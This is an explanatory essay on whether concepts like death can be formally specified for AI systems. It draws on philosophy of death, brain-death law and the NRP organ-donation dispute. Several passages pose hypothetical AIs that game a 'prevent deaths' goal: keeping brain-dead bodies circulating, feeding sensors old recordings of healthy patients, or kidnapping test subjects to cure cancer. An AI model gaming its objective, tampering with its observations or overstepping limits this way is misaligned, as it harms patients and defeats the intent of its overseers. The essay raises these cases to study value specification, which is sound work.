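# Whether complex human concepts such as death can be specified formally for AI systems

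## What it means to specify a concept formally

A formal specification states a concept or goal in a fixed vocabulary, precisely enough that a procedure can apply it without further human judgement. "Even number" has one (an integer divisible by 2), and so does checkmate in chess, but most concepts people care about do not. Philosophers, doctors and AI researchers disagree over whether physical or formal criteria alone can define death, or whether any definition depends at some point on human values and practices. They disagree even though death seems a good candidate for formal specification, since it happens to every animal, doctors certify it daily, and in nearly every case nobody disputes that it has happened. The question matters for AI safety because "prevent deaths" is one of the least controversial goals anyone could give a machine.

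Suppose a hospital tells a system that runs its equipment to "prevent human deaths". To act on this instruction, the system needs a vocabulary for describing the world, whether in terms of atoms, organs, or patients with heart rates. It needs a rule that sorts descriptions in that vocabulary into death and not-death. It also needs a way to observe which description holds, because sensors produce voltages and pixels, which a person or program must translate into descriptions such as "this patient's heart has stopped".

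The vocabulary is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) isolated the problem by deliberately choosing a goal that is easy to define, the amount of diamond in the world, where "diamond" is defined by its atomic structure. But the system's model of the world may be a computer program that predicts observations and has no variable labelled "carbon". Someone then has to work out which patterns inside the program represent atoms, and may have to start again if the system moves to a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem, an ontology being the set of things that a description allows for. The problem is presumably harder for death, since "organism"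 and "brain function" are much further from physics than "carbon atom" is.

### Definition, criterion and test

*On the definition and criterion of death* (Bernat, Culver and Gert, 1981) separates what death is (the definition) from the measurable condition that shows it has occurred (the criterion) and the procedures that check for that condition (the tests). The same distinctions apply to drunk driving. The definition of being too drunk to drive is having drunk so much alcohol that one cannot drive safely. The criterion is a blood alcohol level above some limit, and the test is a breathalyser.

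For death, Bernat and colleagues proposed as the definition the permanent cessation of functioning of the organism as a whole, and as the criterion the total and irreversible loss of functioning of the whole brain. Where a ventilator is running, they wanted fully validated tests of brain function; in most other cases, permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing would do. They also divided the labour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* reports: the definition is mainly work for philosophers, the criterion for lawyers and doctors together, the tests for doctors alone. (Others cut the layers differently. Alexander Capron and Leon Kass had counted four in 1972.)

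The criterion and the tests correspond roughly to the machine's rule and its means of observation. A machine could run on those alone, but the definition gives people a way to tell when the criterion is wrong. For example, without some idea of what a blood alcohol limit is for, nobody could object that it allows a dangerously impaired person to drive.

A condition is necessary for death if nobody is dead without it, and sufficient if everybody who meets it is dead. In *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, Bernat, Culver and Gert insist that a criterion (which they call a "standard" there) must be both necessary and sufficient in every case, not just in the overwhelming majority. A test, by contrast, is only a way of finding out whether someone is dead. They give the example of a person flattened by a steamroller. Anyone can see that the person is dead, but being flattened is not the standard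 of death, because many dead people were never flattened.

They test heartbeat and breathing in the same way. Losing both as spontaneous functions is not sufficient for death, because a man in an iron lung with a pacemaker may have lost both and still be talking. Losing all circulation, including what machines supply, may well be sufficient. But on their view it is not necessary, because a body on a ventilator can have a pulse after all brain function has permanently ceased, and they count that person as dead. The iron lung case convinces nearly everyone, but the ventilator case convinces only people who already accept that loss of brain function is death, the point on which the rival medical and legal standards disagree.

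*Saving the debate* (2025) reports that Bernat also requires a criterion to be measurable and usable by legislators in a statute. The statutory requirement doesn't matter for a machine, but measurability matters even more for a machine than for a doctor, because a machine has no clinical judgement to rely on unless somebody supplies it.

### Borderline cases

Conditions can be right in every case only if every case has a right answer, and for many concepts some cases have none. Varzi's *Vagueness* (2003) sets out the standard account, on which a concept is vague when it has borderline cases. Picasso was bald and the Count of Monte Cristo was not, but some people fall in between, and neither the concept of baldness nor anybody's use of the word fixes the number of hairs that would settle whether they are bald. Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018) turns to logic and mathematics for examples of precise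 terms.

Vague terms also lead to the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and if removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, then a single grain is a heap. By the same argument, if losing one more neuron never turns a living patient into a dead one, then no patient ever dies from losing neurons.

Some cases seem borderline only because information is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes questions that a particular method cannot settle from questions that no method can. Its example of the second kind is whether a two-headed man who has lost one head has been decapitated. If doctors are unsure whether a patient is dead because her scan is blurred, a better scanner could help. But if they know everything relevant and still disagree, she is a true borderline case, and no sensor will resolve the disagreement.

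Vagueness does not rule out a formal specification. The specification can draw a sharp line, as the law often does, for example by making people adults at eighteen. It can also use degrees. The philosopher Baruch Brody, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that "Death is a fuzzy set". A fuzzy set gives each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1, instead of simply including or excluding it. A function that maps every physical state of a body to such a number would be exact. The encyclopedia objects that it would be odd to call Grandmother partly dead, but less dead than Grandfather. That objection is about how people talk, and a machine could still use the function. Choosing the numbers is a harder problem. Somebody has to decide that a given patient scores 0.7 and not 0.4, and it is not obvious what measurement of the patient would show that the decision was wrong.

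### Present instances and the rule for all possible ones

A concept can be clear about everything that exists and still be very unclear about things that could exist but don't. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) imagined a linguist studying the speech of one German speaker, Karl. The linguist points at things and asks Karl whether each is a *Pferd*. This gives the word's extension, the class of things to which Karl applies it. One dictionary-writer might then translate *Pferd* as "horse" and another as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, both translations fit every animal Karl will ever meet. To decide between them, the linguist has to describe a unicorn and ask Karl whether it would be a *Pferd*. The word's intension is the rule that covers these merely possible cases as well as the actual ones.

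Carnap then turned to *Mensch*, human being. Karl has almost no doubt about which animals now alive are human. But if someone describes a creature halfway between man and dog, or man and hawk, he doesn't know whether to call it human, because he has never needed to decide. Carnap concluded that Karl "does not completely understand his own word", and that this does not bother him much, since the unclear part has so little practical importance.

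Carnap was writing against W. V. Quine, who thought that once a word's extension is settled, a dictionary-writer choosing among the rules that fit it cannot be right or wrong. Carnap replied that each rule predicts what Karl would say about described cases, which can be checked by asking him. That reply seems good for unicorns but helps less with the man-hawk, where Karl has no disposition to say anything. Carnap allowed for this by using two conditions, F₁ and F₂. Karl affirms the word of a thing if and only if it has F₁, denies it if and only if it has F₂, and does neither in the gap between them. Carnap also sketched a robot built this way, with one organ that sees an object, another that takes in a description, and a third that receives the word. The robot then affirms, denies or abstains. A formal specification of death could have the same shape, with exact conditions on either side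 and a gap in the middle, but an instruction to prevent deaths would still need to specify how to treat cases in the gap.

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the gap in the concept of death hardly mattered, because breathing, heartbeat and the functioning of the organism all stopped within minutes of each other. Bernat and colleagues observe that nobody considered what to call a person in whom one of these had stopped without the others. Ventilators then created such cases. Bernat and colleagues compare this to a puzzle of William James's, in which a hunter circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving round to the far side. In one sense the hunter has gone around the squirrel, because he has been north, west, south and east of it, but in another he has not, because he has never been behind it. The phrase "go around" had never distinguished the two senses. Likewise, they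 argue, ventilators exposed the lack of a precise concept of death rather than changing the concept.

In their view, the analogy stops here because one sense of death, the end of the organism as a whole, is much closer to what people always meant. But if nobody had considered cases where the senses separate, past usage fits several ways of extending the word equally well, and showing that one of them was the meaning all along takes further argument.

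### Why a goal needs more precision than ordinary speech

Karl's ignorance causes no problems because he never encounters a man-hawk. Speakers can disagree about cases that never occur and still understand each other, and if such a case does occur, they can argue it out then. But a system that searches for high-scoring outcomes may bring such a case about.

Suppose a hospital's AI system must choose between two policies for 1,000 critically ill patients. Under ordinary treatment, 100 of them die by any definition. Under the alternative, machines keep blood circulating in all 1,000 bodies indefinitely, but 600 of the patients lose all brain function. If the system counts a death only when circulation stops, it records 100 deaths under ordinary treatment and none under the alternative, so it chooses the machines. If it uses a whole-brain rule, which counts a death when all brain function is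 lost, it records 100 deaths under ordinary treatment and 600 under the alternative, so it chooses ordinary treatment. The two rules agree about every patient under ordinary treatment, so checking them against ordinary hospital records would not have revealed the difference. The whole-brain rule would still record zero deaths under a third policy that preserved a few brainstem reflexes in each body and nothing else.

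More generally, let N(a) be the number of deaths that the rule counts under policy a, and M(a) the number that the people who gave the instruction would count. The system picks the policy with the lowest N. Even if N and M are equal for every policy anyone has tried, they can differ greatly for the one the system picks. That policy can have a low N precisely because the rule misses deaths that people would count. A speaker's mistakes about strange cases matter in proportion to how often those cases occur, whereas the mistakes of a system that searches for the lowest N matter in proportion to how much they lower N.

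The precision a formal definition needs depends on how wide a range of options the system searches. A program that chooses among three approved drugs will not create new borderline cases between life and death. But a search sometimes finds solutions outside the range its designers had in mind. Soares and Fallenstein cite an evolutionary algorithm, reported by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, that was given the task of producing an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. It turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This single case shows that even a simple search with a simple goal can produce such a result, but not how often this happens.

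### Three questions about a definition

People who argue about formal specification tend to conflate three questions: whether an exact definition of the concept exists, whether people could write it down, and whether a system could learn the concept without a written definition. The answers vary independently. For checkmate, all three are yes. Soares and Fallenstein point out that directly programming a rule to recognise cats in photographs is implausibly difficult, while building a system that learns to recognise them is feasible. Diamond can be defined in one line, but a system might still fail to find diamond in its own model of the world. So even if nobody can write out a definition of death, a machine might still be able to learn the concept, and its success at classifying deaths would not show that a definition exists.

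It is an open question whether death has necessary and sufficient conditions. Winston Chiong argued in 2005 that it has none, only a cluster of features (unconsciousness, no heartbeat, no breathing, decay) that normally go together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument is that every serious candidate definition gives an absurd result in some case. If death is the end of the organism as a whole, then a severed head that still blinks and feels, kept functioning by machines, counts as dead. If death is the loss of personhood, a patient in a vegetative state who breathes unaided also counts as dead. Critics can reply that an existing definition is adequate, or that repeated failures don't prove that no definition can succeed. The encyclopedia's position is that it is too early to judge. If Chiong is right, legislators and engineers can still write an exact definition,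 but they would be choosing it for its usefulness and could not claim to have discovered it.

Learning a concept from examples avoids having to write a definition, but it runs into a version of Carnap's difficulty because many rules fit any finite set of examples. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system trained on scenes of happy people, labelled "good", which then builds simple animatronic figures that imitate happiness. They suggest a system that identifies which features never varied in its examples and asks people about them. That could work for death up to a point, but the system would have to anticipate the ventilator case before the ventilator existed, and the people it asked would have to have an answer.

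### Value specification as a research problem

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Value specification is the part of that research concerned with stating what a system should pursue. Soares and Fallenstein gave it its own section in their agenda, and the reasoning that led them to it explains why it seemed to be a problem.

One starting point for specifying concepts formally is the attempt to define intelligence mathematically. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 measure scores an agent by how well it maximises a reward that depends on what the agent observes. An agent may therefore score well by taking control of its own observations. For example, a system of this kind built to prevent deaths could do very well by feeding its sensors old recordings of healthy patients. So the score has to depend on what happens in the world. But people state their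 goals using notions like "money" or "flourishing humans", not histories of the world, so somebody has to specify how these notions correspond to such histories.

They gave the example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and steals resources and kidnaps test subjects to do it. The operators meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but knowing what counts as bad depends on shared cultural knowledge. They judged that putting such intentions into machine-readable form by hand was "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and proposed that systems learn what to value instead. They also warned that a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended would not necessarily act on it, just as humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives. Apart from the oscillator, these examples are thought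 experiments about machines that did not exist in 2014. They show how an instruction could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

Ten years later Rane and colleagues argued that an AI system and humans need to share the concepts in which they state their values before anyone can align those values, and that a system's fluent use of the same English words does not establish that they do. A machine and a doctor who both endorse "prevent deaths" may agree on very little if they mean different things by "death". The advice to settle the concept before the values is easy to follow for wolves and apples, but for death it assumes that people can decide who is dead without already deciding what they value in a living person. Some of those who have worked on the question think that they cannot.

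## Death in medicine and law

Doctors and legislators could not wait for an answer, because by the 1960s hospitals had patients whose hearts were still beating after their brains had stopped working. The heart has its own pacemaker and can beat without any signal from the brain, as long as it gets oxygen. Breathing needs a signal from the brainstem, at the base of the brain. If the brainstem fails, breathing stops, the blood runs out of oxygen and the heart stops a few minutes later. If the heart fails first, the brain loses its blood supply and the person loses consciousness within seconds. Heartbeat, breathing and brain function therefore used to fail together, so a doctor who found no pulse had no reason to check the brain separately.

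A ventilator pushes air into the lungs even when the brainstem sends no signal to breathe. According to Medscape, after a catastrophic injury the brain can swell until doctors find no function in it, while the ventilator supplies the organs with oxygen and the heart keeps beating.

Transplant surgery made it urgent to decide whether such patients were dead. Surgeons want organs that have had a blood supply until the last moment, but under the dead donor rule, a principle of medical ethics, they may take vital organs only from dead patients. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published a paper defining "irreversible coma". Charles Camosy, a professor of medical humanities, told the Catholic news service OSV News that American law later adopted essentially that committee's language (*Catholic bioethicists*).

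### The Uniform Determination of Death Act

Kansas passed the first American statute on determining death in 1970. The American Bar Association (1975), the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts uniform laws for the states (1978), and the American Medical Association (1979) then proposed rival model statutes. The Commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* combined this work in one text. Its drafters finished it in 1980 and the Bar Association approved it in 1981, so sources date it to either year. Pope, in *Brain Death Statutes*, cites the Commission's count of 40 jurisdictions that have adopted it.

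Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a person is dead if and only if they have sustained either irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". This is close to a formal specification, but the Act also requires doctors to determine death "in accordance with accepted medical standards" and doesn't list those standards.

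The drafters deliberately left the standards out of the Act. In *Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981), the medical consultants to the President's Commission, a federal ethics body that helped develop the Act, explained that they thought it undesirable for legislation or case law to fix any set of tests, presumably because tests improve. The Act instead refers to whatever standards the medical profession currently accepts, so its practical content can change without a legislative vote.

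The consultants also wrote that tests should eliminate errors in which a doctor classifies a living person as dead, but only keep the opposite error as rare as possible. So even the choice of tests depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse, as well as on physiology. A hospital that considered both mistakes equally bad would declare death sooner, using the same instruments on the same patients.

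The word "or" leaves it unclear whether the Act describes two kinds of death or one kind with two signs. Bernat and colleagues hold that there is only one kind, because the loss of all brain function is the criterion and a missing pulse is usually just good evidence of it. But someone who reads the Act literally can take loss of circulation as death in its own right. This difference had almost no practical effect for forty years, but it matters a great deal now that surgeons have found a reason to restart a donor's circulation while keeping blood away from the brain.

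### Three standards and their hard cases

The circulatory standard has the longest history and the simplest tests. Blood carries oxygen to every organ, so all the organs fail when circulation stops permanently. The standard also applies to animals such as horses and fish without requiring a theory of brain function. Its weakness is that a ventilated body counts as alive even when the entire brain has been destroyed. A headless body would apparently have to count as alive too, if surgeons could keep its blood circulating.

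Supporters of the whole-brain standard usually argue that circulation matters because it sustains the organism as a whole. On this view, an organism is more than a collection of living parts, and the brain is the organ that makes the parts work together. Once the whole brain has failed, machines may preserve organs, but there is no longer an organism.

Alan Shewmon, an American neurologist, challenged that argument on its facts. He collected cases of patients diagnosed as brain-dead whose bodies survived on ventilators for months and, in a few cases, years. Some grew, healed wounds and fought off infections. If the parts of these bodies were working together, then either the brain is not what makes an organism's parts work together or the patients were not brain-dead. Critics argued that some of the patients were not brain-dead, and questioned whether doctors had examined them properly. But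 that reply has to hold for every case, because a single correctly diagnosed patient would show that a body can do these things without a functioning brain.

The best-known patient of this kind is Jahi McMath. In 2013 doctors declared her brain-dead after complications from surgery for sleep apnoea. Her family, who had religious objections and had seen her fingers and toes move, fought to keep her on a ventilator and moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exemption for faiths that do not recognise brain death. As OSV News reports, she went through puberty there, with three documented menstrual cycles, and died in 2018 after intestinal surgery. (That a family could change a patient's legal status by crossing a state line is a fact about law, and by itself tells us nothing about her body.)

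The hypothalamus, a part of the brain, controls the release of the hormones that puberty depends on, so McMath's puberty suggests that part of her brain was working. On the literal wording of the Act, that would mean she was not dead by the second condition, whatever the bedside tests had found. A defender of the whole-brain standard could accept this and say that the doctors made a mistake. Or the defender could say that hormone release is not one of the functions that matter, but would then have to explain which functions do, because the Act's wording covers "all functions".

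On the higher-brain standard, a person dies when they permanently lose the capacity for consciousness. The rationale is that everything people value in being alive, including every experience and relationship, depends on that capacity, and a beating heart without it does the person no good. The vegetative state is a difficult case for this standard. Patients in it have periods with their eyes open and often breathe unaided for years, but show no sign of awareness. If they have permanently lost the capacity for awareness, they are dead on this standard, and an undertaker could in principle bury them while they were still breathing. Hardly anybody accepts that conclusion. Supporters can answer that burial is a separate decision that need not immediately follow death, but they then concede that the new definition would no longer settle what people have always used the word "dead" to settle.

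Loss of the capacity for consciousness is also hard to test for. Doctors can observe breathing and reflexes, but they have to infer this capacity from behaviour that a damaged brain may be unable to produce. Under the consultants' rule that no living person may count as dead, that uncertainty alone would require most such patients to be classified as alive. American law has never adopted the standard, and the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Determination of Death* (1986) discusses it under the heading "The Paths Not Taken".

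### The revision that stopped in 2023

The most recent attempt to rewrite the Act also centres on the hypothalamus. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) identifies brain death as the central issue in the controversy over the revision. The usual tests for brain death check for coma, missing brainstem reflexes and the absence of any attempt to breathe, but not for hormones. Doctors applying the Act therefore test only some brain functions, although its criterion covers all functions of the entire brain.

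Testing for more or requiring less could close the gap. The Uniform Law Commission's draft *Determination of Death Act* (June 2023) offered a choice between keeping the old wording and requiring less. Under the new wording, the brain condition would have been permanent coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes, which is very nearly what the tests check for. The draft also replaced "irreversible" (cannot be reversed) with "permanent" (will not be reversed) in both conditions.

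The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops objected in July 2023 that the proposed revision would replace whole-brain death with partial brain death, so that patients could be legally dead while biologically alive. Other organisations also objected, and the Commission put the revision on hold that September, so the 1981 text still stands.

A month later the American Academy of Neurology and two other medical societies, one for child neurology and one for critical care, published a guideline that lets doctors declare brain death even when there is evidence of neuroendocrine function, meaning that the brain is still regulating hormones. Since the Act defers to accepted medical standards, the societies had brought about much of the change that the lawyers had declined to make. The Catholic centre called this a breach in a longstanding consensus. OSV News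 gives only the centre's side, but the centre's point about the Act's wording doesn't depend on its theology, since a patient with a working hypothalamus has not lost all functions of the entire brain.

A neurologist could reply that hormone release from a few surviving cells has as little to do with being alive as the growth of skin cells in a laboratory dish. That may well be right, but OSV News also notes that the hypothalamus may have a role in awareness and in detecting pain. If so, it is not clear that a doctor can disregard its activity.

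### Restarting a donor's circulation

The other part of the proposed revision, the change from "irreversible" to "permanent", matters most for organ donation. Most donors used to be brain-dead patients on ventilators. A growing share are people with severe brain injuries who do not meet the criteria for brain death, but whose families agree to withdraw life support because the patients have no prospect of a meaningful recovery. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US transplant system, counted 943 donors after circulatory death in 2010 and 7,283 in 2024, or 43% of all deceased donors that year (OPTN, 2026).

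In these cases the team withdraws support, the heart stops, and they wait, normally for five minutes, to make sure that it does not restart by itself. Then doctors declare death. The organs have had no oxygen in the meantime, and hearts tolerate this badly. An Australian group therefore took the heart out and restarted it in a machine. A British group at the Royal Papworth Hospital instead connected the dead donor to a pump that oxygenates the blood, so that the heart starts beating again inside the donor's chest and surgeons can see how well it works. This is called normothermic regional perfusion, or NRP ("normothermic" means at normal body temperature). Surgeons clamp the arteries that lead to the head before they start the pump.

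NRP gets blood back to the organs sooner, and the pump costs less than the Australian machine, whose box costs about $75,000. The evidence that NRP gives better results is weaker. Medscape reports that Papworth compared 25 NRP transplants with 85 done by removing the heart first and found no difference in survival, but some evidence that the NRP hearts were in slightly better condition.

In a 2021 statement, the American College of Physicians argued that the procedure undermines the declaration of death that made it lawful, because doctors certify that circulation has stopped irreversibly and then restart it. According to passages in Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024), the College accepted that the donor ends up dead by brain criteria, but only because the surgeons have cut off the brain's blood supply. It described the practice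 as organ retrieval after "the induction of brain death". WESA's *New organ donation technique challenges line between life and death* (2023) quotes the College as saying that "medicine is intervening to ensure death".

### One donor, minute by minute

A hypothetical donor has a severe brain injury but is not brain-dead, and might at best regain a little awareness. Doctors withdraw his ventilator at noon. His circulation stops at 12:20, and they declare him dead at 12:25. Surgeons clamp the arteries to his head and then start the pump at 12:35. The table applies each standard twice, first with "irreversible" (the function cannot be restored) and then with "permanent" (it will not return by itself and nobody will restore it).

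| Standard | 12:20, circulation stops | 12:25, doctors declare death | 12:35, surgeons start the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory, irreversible | Alive: resuscitation could still work | Alive: a pump can restore circulation | Alive: blood is circulating |
| Circulatory, permanent | Alive: the team is going to restore circulation | Alive, for the same reason | Alive: blood is circulating |
| Whole-brain, irreversible | Alive | Probably alive: some function might return if blood did | Unclear at first; dead once no brain function can recover |
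| Whole-brain, permanent | Alive until the last brain functions stop | Dead: function has stopped and nobody will restore it | Dead, if no blood reaches the brain |
| Higher-brain, irreversible | Alive | Probably alive: awareness might return if blood did | Unclear at first; dead once awareness cannot return |
| Higher-brain, permanent | Dead almost at once, when the capacity for awareness stops | Dead | Dead, if no blood reaches the brain |

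Under the current Act, either condition is enough, but each must be irreversible. On a literal reading, the declaration at 12:25 is premature, because the brain may still be able to recover and circulation can still be restarted. The pump restarts it ten minutes later. At some point after the clamps go on, the brain condition is met, and if the surgeons remove the organs after that, the man is already dead. But no doctor has declared him brain-dead, and the clamps helped cause his brain death.

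The two circulatory rows give the same result, which may be surprising because the draft revision offered "permanent" as the more workable word. The word does help with ordinary donation. If nobody is going to use a pump, the donor's circulation has stopped permanently by 12:25, even though a determined team could perhaps still have resuscitated him. If a pump is on the way, his circulation has not stopped permanently. To get the result they want, defenders of NRP must also redefine "circulation" to count only circulation to the brain. In effect, this is a move to the whole-brain row with "permanent", which is where Bernat's reading of the Act, with one criterion and two signs, would put the donor anyway.

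The higher-brain rows depend on the man possibly regaining some awareness. If his injury had already destroyed that capacity, he would have been dead on this standard before noon, with the ventilator still running. In 2025 three American doctors, Sandeep Jauhar, Snehal Patel and Deane Smith, proposed in the *New York Times* that the law should take roughly this view and count irreversibly comatose patients on life support as dead. It would then make no difference whether a pump restarted the heart. The proposal removes the puzzle about NRP by reclassifying as dead many patients who are now legally alive, and its limit to people on life support is hard to justify. If permanent loss of consciousness makes someone dead, a patient who has lost it and breathes unaided should be dead too. The proposal seems to leave out such patients because people would find it unacceptable to count them as dead.

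### What the doctors intend

Suppose two donors are in separate rooms at 12:25, with their bodies in exactly the same state. In the first room, the team plans to do nothing until it removes the kidneys. In the second, the team plans to restart circulation with a pump. Under the circulatory standard that uses "permanent", the first donor is dead and the second is not. No scan or blood test could distinguish them, because they differ only in what the people around them are going to do.

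Permanence depends on what happens later, and intentions matter because they are the best evidence available at the time. If a doctor from another ward comes into the first room at 12:26 and restarts the heart, the loss was never permanent and the declaration was wrong, even though everybody in the room had sincerely intended to leave the patient alone. If the loss does turn out to be permanent, it was permanent from 12:20, and the five minutes served only to find that out. The waiting period is therefore a test in Bernat and colleagues' sense, but part of what it tests for lies in the future.

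AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement from the association of American organ procurement organisations, stresses that the patient's own medical team determines death, independently of the people who recover the organs. This independence protects patients from a conflict of interest. But if death means permanent loss of circulation, the treating doctors cannot establish it independently of the recovery team, because they need to know what that team will do ten minutes later.

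Defining death as permanent loss of circulation would cause a worse problem for a machine that had some control over treatment. Suppose an AI system runs a resuscitation unit under the rule "resuscitate every patient who is not dead", using this definition, and nobody else will intervene. If the system resuscitates a patient successfully, it has followed the rule, because the patient was not dead. It has also followed the rule if it does nothing and the heart does not restart by itself, because the loss of circulation is then permanent and the patient was dead. Although the definition is precise, the rule gives the system no reason to choose resuscitation over doing nothing.

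Whether a loss of circulation is "irreversible" depends on who is nearby and what equipment they have, although the word looks safer because it seems to describe only the body. A heart that stops on a mountain may be beyond rescue when the same heart in an operating theatre would not be. Asking what any possible technology could restore might remove this dependence, but it leads towards information-theoretic death, which is the loss of the brain structure that holds a person's memories. By that standard, hospitals have probably always declared people dead too early.

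### Critics, defenders and the 2026 policy

Some critics of NRP argue from irreversibility and others from permanence. Harry Peled, a cardiologist who supports donation after circulatory death but opposes NRP, told Medscape that American law requires irreversible cessation and that the pump shows the cessation was not irreversible. Yet he accepts the Australian method because nobody restarts the circulation. That reason concerns permanence, since the donor's circulation was just as reversible at 12:25 under either method. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, is more consistent. She told a reporter for NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that death by circulatory criteria means that nobody will try to re-establish circulation, and that NRP does exactly that. In her view, surgeons are "taking organs from people who are no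 longer dead".

Defenders reply that only circulation to the brain matters. Two American transplant societies, AST and ASTS, say that NRP restores blood to selected organs after death and does not resuscitate anybody, and that surgeons must actively prevent blood from reaching the brain to uphold the dead donor rule. A British and Canadian proposal of 2020 refers to "maintaining the permanence principle" during NRP. HRSA (2025), the US agency that oversees the transplant system, included the proposal in a list of relevant research it sent to OPTN. The reasoning is coherent, and without it, it would be hard to explain why ordinary cardiac massage could bring a man back to life while a pump that sends no blood to his brain could not. But it is a whole-brain argument, and doctors use it to defend a declaration of death they made on circulatory grounds. Anji Wall, a transplant surgeon who led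 a working group on NRP, told Kusterbeck that the group was partly meant to communicate how the procedure fits ethical and legal conceptions of death, so its 14 recommendations are of little use as independent evidence that the procedure does fit them.

If the defence depends on the brain getting no blood, it also depends on the surgery going as planned. AST and ASTS cite clinical studies that found no blood flow to the brain when surgeons took the proper measures. However, OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) acknowledged verified reports of blood reaching the brain, which it called extremely rare, and listed failed clamps, unusual anatomy and unrecognised side vessels as possible causes. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who was the first to report such cases to HRSA, told NPR that teams had seen signs of life during them. The studies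 and the reports can both be right, because studies of careful teams do not show how often blood reaches the brain when surgeons take less care.

HRSA ordered OPTN to set up a working group, which spent much of 2026 considering how to address this. In its *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, OPTN told surgeons to cut the arteries above the clamps as well, so that any blood leaking past the clamps would drain out before reaching the brain. It also told them not to use paralysing drugs, which could hide an attempt to breathe. If signs of life appeared, the donor was to return immediately to the original medical team's care.

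The group then had to define a sign of life and could not agree. In the minutes, OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026), members disagree over whether a moving diaphragm means that blood has reached the brain or is only a spinal reflex, and several say that the research does not settle it. They did agree that the recovery team should stop and leave the patient's clinical team to reassess him. Engineers often handle borderline cases this way, by detecting them with little effort, halting and handing them to someone else. This is fairly sensible, but it assumes that whoever receives the case has a way to decide it.

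On 6 November 2026 the OPTN board approved the first phase of the first national US policy on NRP, due to take effect on 6 December. According to NPR, surgeons are to cut the vessels to the head as well as clamp them, and the policy recommends against paralysing drugs. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, says NRP is ethical, and safe when done properly. He also points to the organ shortage it could relieve. More than 109,000 Americans are on the waiting list, and about 12 die each day for want of an organ. Morgan doubts that the policy adds much protection, since critics say most surgeons already do both, and she objects that the board introduced it as an emergency measure before the public could comment. Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, says the fundamental questions remain unresolved.

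Members of the public had asked the network one of those questions. In OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community*, the passage headed "Circulation and Restoration of Function and the Definition of Death" covers cut vessels, paralysing drugs and the duty to stop if signs of life appear, but it does not define death. The network apparently assumes that a donor with no blood flow to the brain is dead. That assumption is defensible, but the Act does not include it.

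### Whether the disagreement shows that there is no answer

Experts can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, so their disputes about death don't show that it has no correct definition. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, and the continents were moving the whole time. Part of the dispute over NRP is also factual. Better measurements could establish whether blood gets past a clamp and whether a twitch of the diaphragm comes from the spinal cord.

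Ross and Lynch, on the other hand, could agree about every measurement and still disagree about the donor at 12:35. He is therefore a borderline case for now, but that may only be because one of them is reasoning badly. People on both sides also have reasons to prefer one answer. Transplant surgeons have patients who will die without a heart, and the Catholic centre has a doctrine that, in its own words, can never accept partial brain death. With such motives, the two sides could disagree indefinitely even if there were a right answer. They could also disagree indefinitely because death is only a cluster of properties that usually go together, as Winston Chiong holds, and we can't tell from the dispute alone which explanation is correct.

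Agreement on a definition would not have settled much either. Forty jurisdictions adopted a text that requires the loss of all brain functions, but doctors there kept using tests that do not check for all of them.

The drafting history supports the narrower conclusion that a complete description of the patient's body is not enough to apply the Act or the alternative wording of 2023. One also has to know what the medical profession accepts and, for "permanent", what the people in the room will do. These requirements are specific to the two texts, and a legislator could write a statute without them. For example, a statute might count a person as dead once the brain has had no blood flow for sixty minutes at normal body temperature. A machine could apply that rule using two sensors, without any information about people's intentions. The legislator would still have to justify choosing sixty minutes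 rather than thirty, based partly on when brain cells stop being recoverable and partly on how much risk of declaring a living person dead is acceptable.

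## Death as a state of a physical or mathematical system

The sixty minutes in that imaginary statute would be a legislator's choice, even if an informed one. A definition independent of law and custom would have to base the boundary on how the dying thing itself works. Researchers have written such exact definitions for a living cell, an idealised learning agent and a pattern on a grid. In each case a person had to supply something before doing the mathematics, and the definitions are relevant to human death only if people could agree on what to supply.

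### A cell that cannot get back

As with the ventilator patient, microbiologists disagree about whether some bacteria are dead, because the bacteria no longer grow in culture but still seem viable by other measures. Himeoka, Horiguchi and Kobayashi (2024), in *A theoretical basis for cell deaths*, point out that this debate lacks a clear definition of death. They propose that a cell is dead if no adjustment of its chemistry could ever bring it back to a living state.

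They describe the cell with one equation:

dx/dt = S J(u, x)

Here x lists the concentrations of the cell's chemicals, and dx/dt is how fast they change. J lists the speed of every reaction. S, the stoichiometric matrix, lists how many molecules of each chemical each reaction consumes or produces. u lists what the cell can adjust, chiefly the activity of its enzymes, proteins that speed up reactions. The model leaves out chance, so x and u together determine what happens next.

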